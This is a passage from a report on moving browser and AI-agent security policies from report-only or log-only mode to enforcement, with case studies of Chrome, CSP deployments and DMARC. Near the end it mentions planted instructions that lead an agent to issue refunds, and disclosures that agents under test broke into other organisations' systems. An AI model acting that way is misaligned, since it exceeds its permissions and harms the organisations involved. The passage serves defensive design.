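The rollout was still unfinished in 2026. In January, *Intent to Ship* (Chao, 2026) split the permission in two, one for the local network and one for programs on the visitor's computer, and kept the old name working so existing settings wouldn't break. Chrome delayed the prompt for WebSockets, a type of long-lived connection, from version 144 to 147. *Intent to Extend Experiment* (Chromestatus) attributes the delay to holidays and companies' concerns, and extends the exemption for unencrypted pages from version 146 to 152.

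### Third-party cookies: a trial that couldn't settle the question

After the 2020 change, any site could still use third-party cookies if it labelled them. These cookies belong to a site other than the one in the address bar, and advertisers use them to follow people across the web. In January 2020, Google announced plans to phase them out of Chrome within two years, but it then postponed the date several times.

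On 4 January 2024, Chrome began blocking third-party cookies for a random 1% of its users. The trial had good ways to detect and limit technical breakage. If someone reloaded a page several times, Chrome treated this as a sign of breakage and offered to allow the cookies on that site temporarily. Sites could also apply for more time if the block broke something other than advertising.

But counting broken pages could not show how the removal would affect competition or revenue. Rivals feared that the removal would strengthen Google's own advertising business, and in 2022 Google had made legally binding commitments to the UK's Competition and Markets Authority not to go ahead until the authority's concerns were resolved. Publishers and advertising companies wanted to know how much revenue they would lose, and they used the same 1% of browsers to test Google's proposed replacements.

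In April 2024, Google again postponed the removal of third-party cookies, citing conflicting feedback from the industry, regulators and developers. In July, it dropped the plan and proposed to let users choose instead, pointing to the work required and the effect on publishers and advertisers. In April 2025, it also dropped the separate prompt for that choice, so third-party cookies stayed on by default and the existing settings didn't change.

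Technical breakage probably wasn't the deciding factor. Apple's Safari had blocked third-party cookies by default since March 2020, and most sites evidently worked without them. But Apple depended far less on web advertising and had given no such commitments. By contrast, the stated reasons for delaying Chrome's private-network checks were almost entirely technical.

### New features that start out restricted

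A new feature has no existing users, so a browser maker can restrict it from the first day without breaking anything. Chrome's main tool for this is Permissions Policy, which controls which pages and embedded frames may use a feature.

The default matters because few site owners change it. Web Almanac's *Security* chapter found the Permissions Policy header on only 3.7% of mobile sites in 2025. The most common value, in about 12% of the mobile headers, opts out of an advertising feature that Google abandoned in 2022. Some owners will evidently act to turn off a feature they dislike, but the vast majority of sites keep the browser maker's default.

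Chrome's built-in AI features, which let a page use a language model on the visitor's computer, start with the restrictive default `self`. The page in the address bar and frames from the same origin can use them, but a frame from another site, such as an advertisement, can't unless the page grants it access. Each feature has its own name in Permissions Policy, such as `summarizer`, `translator` or `language-model`. The summariser and translator have been in stable Chrome since version 138, released in June 2025. The Prompt API, which accepts free-form instructions, was still in a trial for websites at the start of 2026.

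WebMCP, a newer feature, lets a page offer functions, such as "search products" or "add to basket", that a visitor's AI agent can call directly instead of reading the screen and clicking. Chrome opened it to early testers behind a setting in February 2026. Its draft specification is still changing, but it appears to use the same `self` default, under the name `tools`.

This default would not stop the online shop's forgotten instalment script from using the language model, because Permissions Policy applies to whole pages and frames, not to individual scripts. The script runs in the shop's own page, so it could use the model as freely as the shop's own code. To prevent that, the owner would have to turn the feature off for the whole page or remove the script.

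New features can also break old pages. When Chrome gave scripts access to its reporting system, it added the name `Report` to every page. A search of the HTTP Archive had suggested that the risk was very low, but a popular business application relied on that name not existing. The application failed when the change reached stable Chrome, and Google had to issue an emergency release.

Starting with a restrictive default helps mainly because a browser maker can loosen a default more easily than tighten it. If `self` turns out to be too strict, Chrome can open the language model to more frames without any working page losing access. Tightening the default would be harder. If sites use visitors' computers for work the visitors never asked for, for example, Chrome will have to count the pages that depend on the default, warn their owners and find out what breaks.

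## From observation to enforcement: what happens in practice

Chrome's engineers can tie a new restriction to a numbered release, but they still sometimes postpone it for years. Website owners and agent operators often have no schedule. Nobody complains about a candidate policy in report-only mode, so it can stay there indefinitely.

### What 449 sites did after testing

The best evidence on how often observation leads to enforcement covers 2012 to 2018. Roth and colleagues traced the CSP headers of 10,000 popular sites over that period using the Internet Archive, which stores dated copies of web pages. They found 449 sites that had used report-only mode to try a content restriction, which limits where scripts and other resources may come from.

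| What the site did by the end of 2018 | Sites | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced no CSP of any kind | 233 | 52% |
| Enforced a CSP, but without a content restriction | 86 | 19% |
| Enforced a content restriction | 130 | 29% |

In all, 216 sites went on to enforce some kind of CSP. Of the 86 that left out the content restriction, 78 used CSP to require encrypted connections and 23 used it to control which other sites could display their pages in a frame, including 15 that did both. Neither use requires the owner to know every script on the page.

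More than half of the paper's 449 sites never enforced anything, but the paper gives two figures for how many. The detailed analysis gives 233, while the introduction and discussion give 251, or 56%. The safer figure is 233, because only it adds up to 449 with the 216 sites that did enforce.

Roth and colleagues treat this mainly as evidence that CSP is too complex for many site owners. They also offer a kinder interpretation, that report-only mode let these owners discover a policy would break their site before they enforced it. Each interpretation probably fits some of the sites. AliExpress, an online marketplace, began testing a policy in September 2015 that allowed inline scripts, `eval` and content from up to 35 other sites. By June 2016 its report-only policy allowed content from anywhere, and the policy it later enforced only upgraded connections to encrypted ones. If the owners had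 concluded that a strict allowlist was impractical, they learned this without an outage.

The rollout at AARP, an American organisation, appears to have stalled. AARP spent a month in 2017 testing a policy that disallowed inline scripts and `eval`, then allowed both again. A year later, the weaker policy was still in report-only mode, and its enforced policy controlled only framing. The archive can't show whether anyone was still reading the reports.

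"Never enforced" also means "not enforced by the end of 2018". A site that started testing that autumn had only a few weeks to finish, and one that needed several years would have counted as a failure even if it began enforcing later.

The 130 sites that enforced a content restriction weren't all well protected either. In December 2018, 378 of the 421 sites that restricted scripts still allowed all inline scripts, so an attacker who could inject code into a page could usually run it. Only 40 sites in the study had a strict policy that lasted. Sixteen of those were adult sites with identical allowlists. Their operators seem to have removed the inline event handlers from one site, enforced the policy there, and moved on to the next a week or two later.

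### Airbnb's repeated attempts

Airbnb took three years and four months to get from its first report-only policy to an enforced allowlist that lasted until the end of the study:

| Date | What Airbnb did |
|---|---|
| 12 November 2014 | Started a report-only policy that allowed scripts from 17 sites |
| 28 March 2015 | Allowed scripts from any encrypted address, still in report-only mode, after the list had grown to 21 sites |
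| 1 May 2015 | Enforced the policy |
| 9 May 2015 | Removed CSP altogether |
| 22 May 2015 | Enforced a policy again, with scripts allowed from any encrypted address |
| 8 December 2017 | Began testing a limited list of sites in report-only mode |
| 13 January 2018 | Enforced a limited list |
| 16 January 2018 | Went back to allowing any encrypted address |
| 13 March 2018 | Enforced a limited list again, and kept it |

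Between May 2015 and December 2017, Airbnb changed its enforced Content Security Policy (CSP) 222 times. Every change added or removed the hash of an inline script. Throughout, the policy would have let an attacker load a script from any server over an encrypted connection. Anyone counting sites with an enforced CSP would still have counted Airbnb as a success.

After five weeks of testing, the limited list failed within three days. It held after another eight weeks of testing and 29 changes to the report-only policy. No outsider knows what went wrong in January, so this case doesn't show that other sites also need about three months. Roth and colleagues could match only 10 of 106 changes in Airbnb's list of allowed sites to a change on its home page. They explained another 15 by following the links on that page, which took more than 100,000 requests to the archive.

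Airbnb's list of allowed sites settled at 33, with only two added after March 2018. But Airbnb still changed its policy almost daily, because every edit to an inline script changes the script's hash.

### Dropbox

Dropbox used nonces to allow its inline scripts. A nonce is a random value that the server creates for each response and adds to both the policy and every inline script it allows. An attacker can't guess the value, and developers can edit a script without changing the policy.

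Dropbox enforced CSP in stages. According to Akhawe, the company's security engineer, it ran its policy in report-only mode for months before it blocked anything. It then tested nonces for nearly a month. *[CSP] Unsafe-inline and nonce deployment* (Akhawe, 2015) describes the changes that nonces required. Dropbox built its pages with a software library, so its engineers changed the library to add the nonce to every script automatically. Old pages also contained many inline event handlers, which can't carry a nonce. Dropbox had already told its developers to stop writing these, and it used a program to convert the remaining ones into scripts.

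Any security holes in the old handlers remained after the conversion. Dropbox accepted this risk and planned to replace the handlers over time.

After that, the engineers tracked down and fixed violations, which Akhawe calls tedious. "After a couple of weeks" they felt comfortable enforcing the policy. He doesn't say how low the number of reports had to be, but he had already ruled out waiting for zero because visitors' browser extensions would keep causing reports whatever Dropbox did. He also thanks the whole company, since a change like this needs work from teams outside security.

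Dropbox also enforced an imperfect policy. *The Unexpected Eval*, from the same series of posts, acknowledges that the policy still allowed `eval`, which left attackers an opening. About a decade later, the live header that Report URI quotes still included nonces and allowed `eval`. If Dropbox had waited to enforce nonces until it could also ban `eval`, it might still be in report-only mode.

### GOV.UK

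GOV.UK, the British government's main website, took much longer. *Experimenting with Content Security Policy on GOV.UK* (2015) describes its first trial, which began in a period set aside for repairs and experiments. A developer built a small program to collect reports and added a report-only header to the home page, but only in the site's preview environment. A test like that can show that the header and the collector work, but not what the public relies on.

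The trial policy had to allow all inline scripts. GOV.UK used one to mark pages in browsers that run JavaScript, and wanted to keep it inline so that pages would load quickly. Hashes could have allowed this one script, but browsers didn't support them widely yet.

GOV.UK later put its policy in a library that its applications share. An early version, *Module: GovukContentSecurityPolicy*, contains a comment explaining that the policy would allow inline scripts until the team could "conclusively document" them all and had a better way to filter out junk reports. A later version of the module uses nonces and no longer generally allows inline scripts. If an old application needs an exception, its developers have to make it in that application.

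GOV.UK began enforcing its policy in summer 2023, "following a number of years running in report-only mode", according to the developer manual's page *Content Security Policy on GOV.UK*. GOV.UK left out Whitehall, a publishing application, because developers were already retiring the part of it that displayed pages to the public. GOV.UK might extend enforcement to internal administration applications later.

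The manual doesn't explain why GOV.UK switched to enforcement in 2023. The code comment suggests that undocumented scripts and noisy reports delayed it. Report URI's *GOV.UK ran CSP in report-only for years*, which draws on the site's public decision records, presents the long observation as a deliberate, professional choice. But Report URI sells report collection, and nothing in GOV.UK's own documents shows that GOV.UK needed years of observation. According to the decision record, GOV.UK set the policy separately in about fifteen applications, instead of once for the whole site, so that a mistake would affect only one application at a time. It accepted that the policies would be less consistent.

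| | Dropbox | GOV.UK |
|---|---|---|
| Time in report-only mode | Months for the first policy, then nearly a month for nonces | "A number of years" |
| Main changes | Nonces added by the page-building library, old event handlers converted | Nonces and a shared policy, with exceptions in individual applications |
| Reason for the switch | Engineers were comfortable after fixing violations | Not documented |
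| Left for later | `eval` | Whitehall and internal applications |

Both organisations were still receiving violation reports when they started enforcing their policies. GOV.UK was receiving so many false reports that it expected to turn off reporting once it enforced the policy, though Report URI found a reporting address still in the live header. Both also made most of their changes in shared code, which would be harder for a site whose pages come from a dozen unrelated systems. And because both wrote about their success, they aren't a fair sample of the organisations that tried.

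### Adoption in June 2026

More recent figures come from Helme (2026), who crawled a list of the million most popular sites on 13 June 2026 and got responses from 819,002:

| Measure | Sites | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced CSP header | 170,057 | 20.8% of responding sites |
| Report-only CSP header | 9,979 | 1.2% of responding sites |
| Reporting configured in CSP | 8,134 | 4.8% of sites with CSP |
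| DMARC record | 398,597 | 48.7% of responding sites |
| DMARC in monitor-only mode | 204,769 | 51.4% of DMARC records |

DMARC is a setting that lets a domain's owner tell mail servers how to treat messages that falsely claim to come from that domain. The owner can ask servers to reject these messages, quarantine them, or only monitor them. Monitoring is email's equivalent of report-only mode.

Enforced CSP was about 17 times as common as report-only CSP in 2026, compared with 6.5 times in August 2015. This might mean that fewer owners test their policies first, but it could also mean that they test for less time. The number of sites in report-only mode at any moment depends on both:

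```
sites in report-only mode = sites that start each month
                            × average months they stay
```

About 10,000 sites would be in report-only mode at any time if 10,000 started every month and each stayed for one month, or if 100 started every month and each stayed for 100 months. A single crawl therefore can't show whether most sites in the mode are running brief, successful tests or have left abandoned tests in place.

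Report URI's *10 years of watching the web* says that 51.4% of DMARC records "never left" monitor-only mode, but a single crawl can't show that. Some owners may have published their record the week before the crawl, and others may have tried enforcement and gone back. Following the same domains for several years would show how many stayed in monitor-only mode throughout.

Helme runs Report URI, so he has a commercial interest in persuading site owners that they need reports, although he publishes the raw data for others to check. The crawl covers only home pages. He notes that many of his customers use the service only on sensitive pages, such as payment forms, so reporting is probably more common than 4.8% on those. Even so, most sites that enforce CSP on their home page seem to receive no violation reports for that page, so they would learn of new breakage there from complaints.

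### Why rollouts stall

No study has measured how often each obstacle stops a rollout, but some recur in the evidence. One is that the person who writes the policy doesn't control what it restricts. A security engineer may draft the shop's policy, while the marketing staff choose the advertising scripts and an outside company maintains the payment form. Roth and colleagues examined 63 sites that had given up an enforced content restriction and could reproduce a violation on 15 of them. Code from other companies, which a site owner can't rewrite, caused violations on nine of the 15, and the site's own code caused them on eight.

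Features spread much faster when site owners don't have to do anything to enable them. Helme found a header for another kind of browser report on 289,021 sites, and about 97% of them had the reports sent to Cloudflare, a hosting and security company that turns the feature on by default.

Report-only mode also has no natural end. The reports look the same after two years as after two weeks, and there is no deadline after which doing nothing causes trouble.

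Meanwhile, the site keeps changing. Suppose the shop has 50 unexplained violations, staff settle six a week, and new code adds five. The backlog shrinks by one a week and takes almost a year to clear. If staff settle only five a week, they never clear it. The problem is that developers keep adding code that violates the candidate policy, but the owner may think the team is slow.

Noise in the reports makes it harder to tell when testing is finished. A comment in GOV.UK's code listed junk reports as one reason to keep allowing inline scripts. When Roth and colleagues surveyed site operators, some asked for better ways to collect and combine the warnings from visitors' browsers.

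An engineer can also be better off delaying enforcement, even when the delay is bad for the online shop she works for. If she enforces a policy and the checkout stops working, her manager will know within the hour that her change caused it. If she waits and an attacker steals customers' card numbers, most people will blame the attacker, and few will ask why a policy that could have stopped the theft was still in report-only mode.

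That explanation is conjecture, but operators do seem to think mainly about breakage. Roth and colleagues wrote to sites about a weakness in their framing protection, and 117 replied. Of these, 24 said they had tried a CSP content restriction and postponed or abandoned it. In a follow-up survey, 23 of the 31 operators who knew about CSP said their site wouldn't work straight away under a reasonably secure policy. Security professionals who answered the same questions after a conference talk were more optimistic. Half of the 18 who considered CSP worthwhile thought their site could run such a policy.

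### Exit rules

An exit rule is a condition, written down before observation begins, that determines when it ends. A useful set has an answer to each of these obstacles:

| Obstacle | Exit rule |
|---|---|
| Nobody owns the decision | One named person can order repairs, approve exceptions and start enforcement. |
| No deadline | Enforcement starts on a set date unless that person records a reason and a new date. |
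| The site keeps changing | New code has to comply with the candidate policy from the first day, so the backlog contains only old violations. |
| Noisy reports | Staff have to explain the violations that recur, but the reports don't have to stop. |
| Blame only for outages | Whoever approves an extension also signs for the attacks that the policy could have stopped in the meantime. |

For the shop, the owner might write that enforcement will begin for 5% of customers on 1 June if:

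- the observation window has covered a month end and at least 30,000 checkout sessions
- someone has explained every violation that appeared in three or more of those sessions
- a deliberate violation has produced a report in each major browser
- staff have practised a rollback.

Violations seen only once or twice are also worth a quick look, since one may come from the forgotten instalment script. But if the owner requires an explanation for every one, a single visitor with an unusual browser extension can delay enforcement.

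For its refund limit, the retailer should count customers instead of sessions toward the minimum. It should also require that no active permission has changed during the window and that all evaluations are complete.

If the shop misses the date, the owner could allow one extension of a month and then split the policy. The parts that cause no trouble go into the enforced header, and the rest stays in report-only mode with a new date. Many sites in the 2012 to 2018 study did something similar. Of the 86 sites that enforced a CSP without a content restriction, 79 had tested the encryption or framing rules alongside the restriction and then dropped only the restriction.

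Someone who has read the reports should turn on enforcement, rather than software doing it automatically at a deadline. They should do it on a working day, with staff available to reverse it. The rules should also allow for cancellation. If the shop would have to replace its whole payment system to satisfy the policy, the owner may reasonably decide against enforcement, and should then record why and turn off the report-only header. Otherwise a later colleague may assume the work is still going on.

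### What another month of waiting costs

The value of further observation falls quickly. Suppose the shop has a steady m sessions a month and has observed for k months without seeing a particular behaviour. The total number of sessions is k × m, so the 3/n bound gives:

```
share of sessions affected     ≤ 3 / (k × m)
sessions affected per month    ≤ m × 3 / (k × m) = 3 / k
```

After one month, any single behaviour that hasn't appeared probably affects no more than about three sessions a month, whether the shop has 10,000 sessions or 10 million.

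| Months observed | Upper bound on affected sessions per month | Reduction gained in the latest month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 12 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

The risk of an attack doesn't fall in the same way. Suppose there is a 1% chance each month of an attack that the policy would stop and that would cost the shop $200,000. Each month of waiting then costs $2,000 on average. Suppose also that a blocked checkout loses a $400 order and that the shop takes a month to notice and repair a broken feature. A second month of observation saves at most 1.5 × $400, or $600, for each forgotten script, so it is worthwhile only if the shop has at least four such scripts, all at the upper bound. A third month is worthwhile only if the shop has at least ten.

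These prices are invented, and a real owner would struggle to estimate the chance of an attack. The calculation also leaves out some good reasons to wait. The bound doesn't cover an annual sale that hasn't happened yet, and some features, such as a fraud check, cost far more than one order when they fail. If the candidate policy is so loose that an attacker could bypass it, enforcing it would achieve little, so waiting adds little risk.

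A security incident may also determine when enforcement starts, as it did for Wikimedia. An owner who waits for certainty could end up enforcing in an emergency, with less preparation than a deadline would have allowed.

### Actions that nobody can undo

Logging violations without blocking them is riskier when an agent can make payments, delete data or send messages. If an attacker plants instructions that lead to a $2,000 refund, the log entry helps investigators, but the money may not be recoverable. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents under test had broken into other organisations' systems. A log-only rule would have recorded the agents' connections to those systems without preventing them.

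The right starting mode depends on whether anyone can reverse the action and whether the agent has a legitimate reason to take it:

| Kind of action | Example | Start with |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm and no known legitimate use | A support agent deletes the customer database | Enforcement |
| Irreversible, occasionally legitimate | A refund of $2,000 | Approval by a person |
| Irreversible, part of everyday work | An email confirming an order | An enforced limit, such as sending only to the customer's own address, with tighter rules in log-only mode |
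| Easily reversed | A change to a label on an order | Log-only mode |

Enforcing at once can still break something. The support agent might turn out to delete test accounts every night, which enforcement would block. But an error message about a test account is much easier to fix than a deleted database, so the risk is worth taking. Enforcing at once also makes sense for a new agent that has no users yet.

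Requiring approval delays legitimate work but doesn't block it. It protects the retailer only if the people approving requests read them, and Anthropic's paid testers let most of the dangerous commands through. The retailer should therefore ask for approval rarely. A manager can review each large refund properly if they come up in 2% of conversations, but will soon start approving requests without reading them if every refund needs a click.

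Some irreversible actions can be made reversible. The retailer could hold large refunds for a day before paying them, move deleted files to a recovery folder, and delay outgoing messages by ten minutes. This makes log-only testing much safer, provided someone reads the log before the hold expires.

A looser enforced limit also caps the damage during a test. If the retailer enforces its $5,000 limit while it tests the $1,000 one, an attacker who gets 20 refunds through before anyone notices can take just under $100,000. Without the enforced limit, the attacker could take whatever they asked for. A daily limit on total refunds would lower the cap further, because the attacker couldn't avoid it by making more requests.

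### Moving an existing protection back to report-only mode

Testing a new restriction in report-only mode does not make a site less secure, but moving an existing protection back to report-only mode does, because attacks it used to block begin to work. On the web, attackers can see this change because the header goes to every visitor.

Returning to report-only mode is reasonable just after enforcement begins. If the shop enforces its policy at ten o'clock and customers can't pay at five past, the owner should reverse the change immediately, and the shop is then no worse off than it was that morning. Going back is riskier when a rule has been enforced for two years, because developers may have come to rely on it as a second barrier and checked their own code less carefully. While the rule is off, they may also add scripts that will break when it is restored.

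Roth and colleagues counted 29 attempts by ResearchGate, a network for scientists, to enforce a working CSP. The site then moved its policy to report-only mode on 13 September 2018 and removed CSP altogether eleven weeks later.

When an old rule starts to block something legitimate, the owner can usually add a narrow exception and keep enforcing the rest of the policy. If the rule needs a larger revision, the owner can test the new version in report-only mode while still enforcing the old one. Similarly, an agent's operator should avoid switching a whole AgentCore engine to log-only to fix one faulty permission. If there is no alternative, the operator should schedule enforcement to resume within hours rather than weeks, and require approval for payments and deletions until then.
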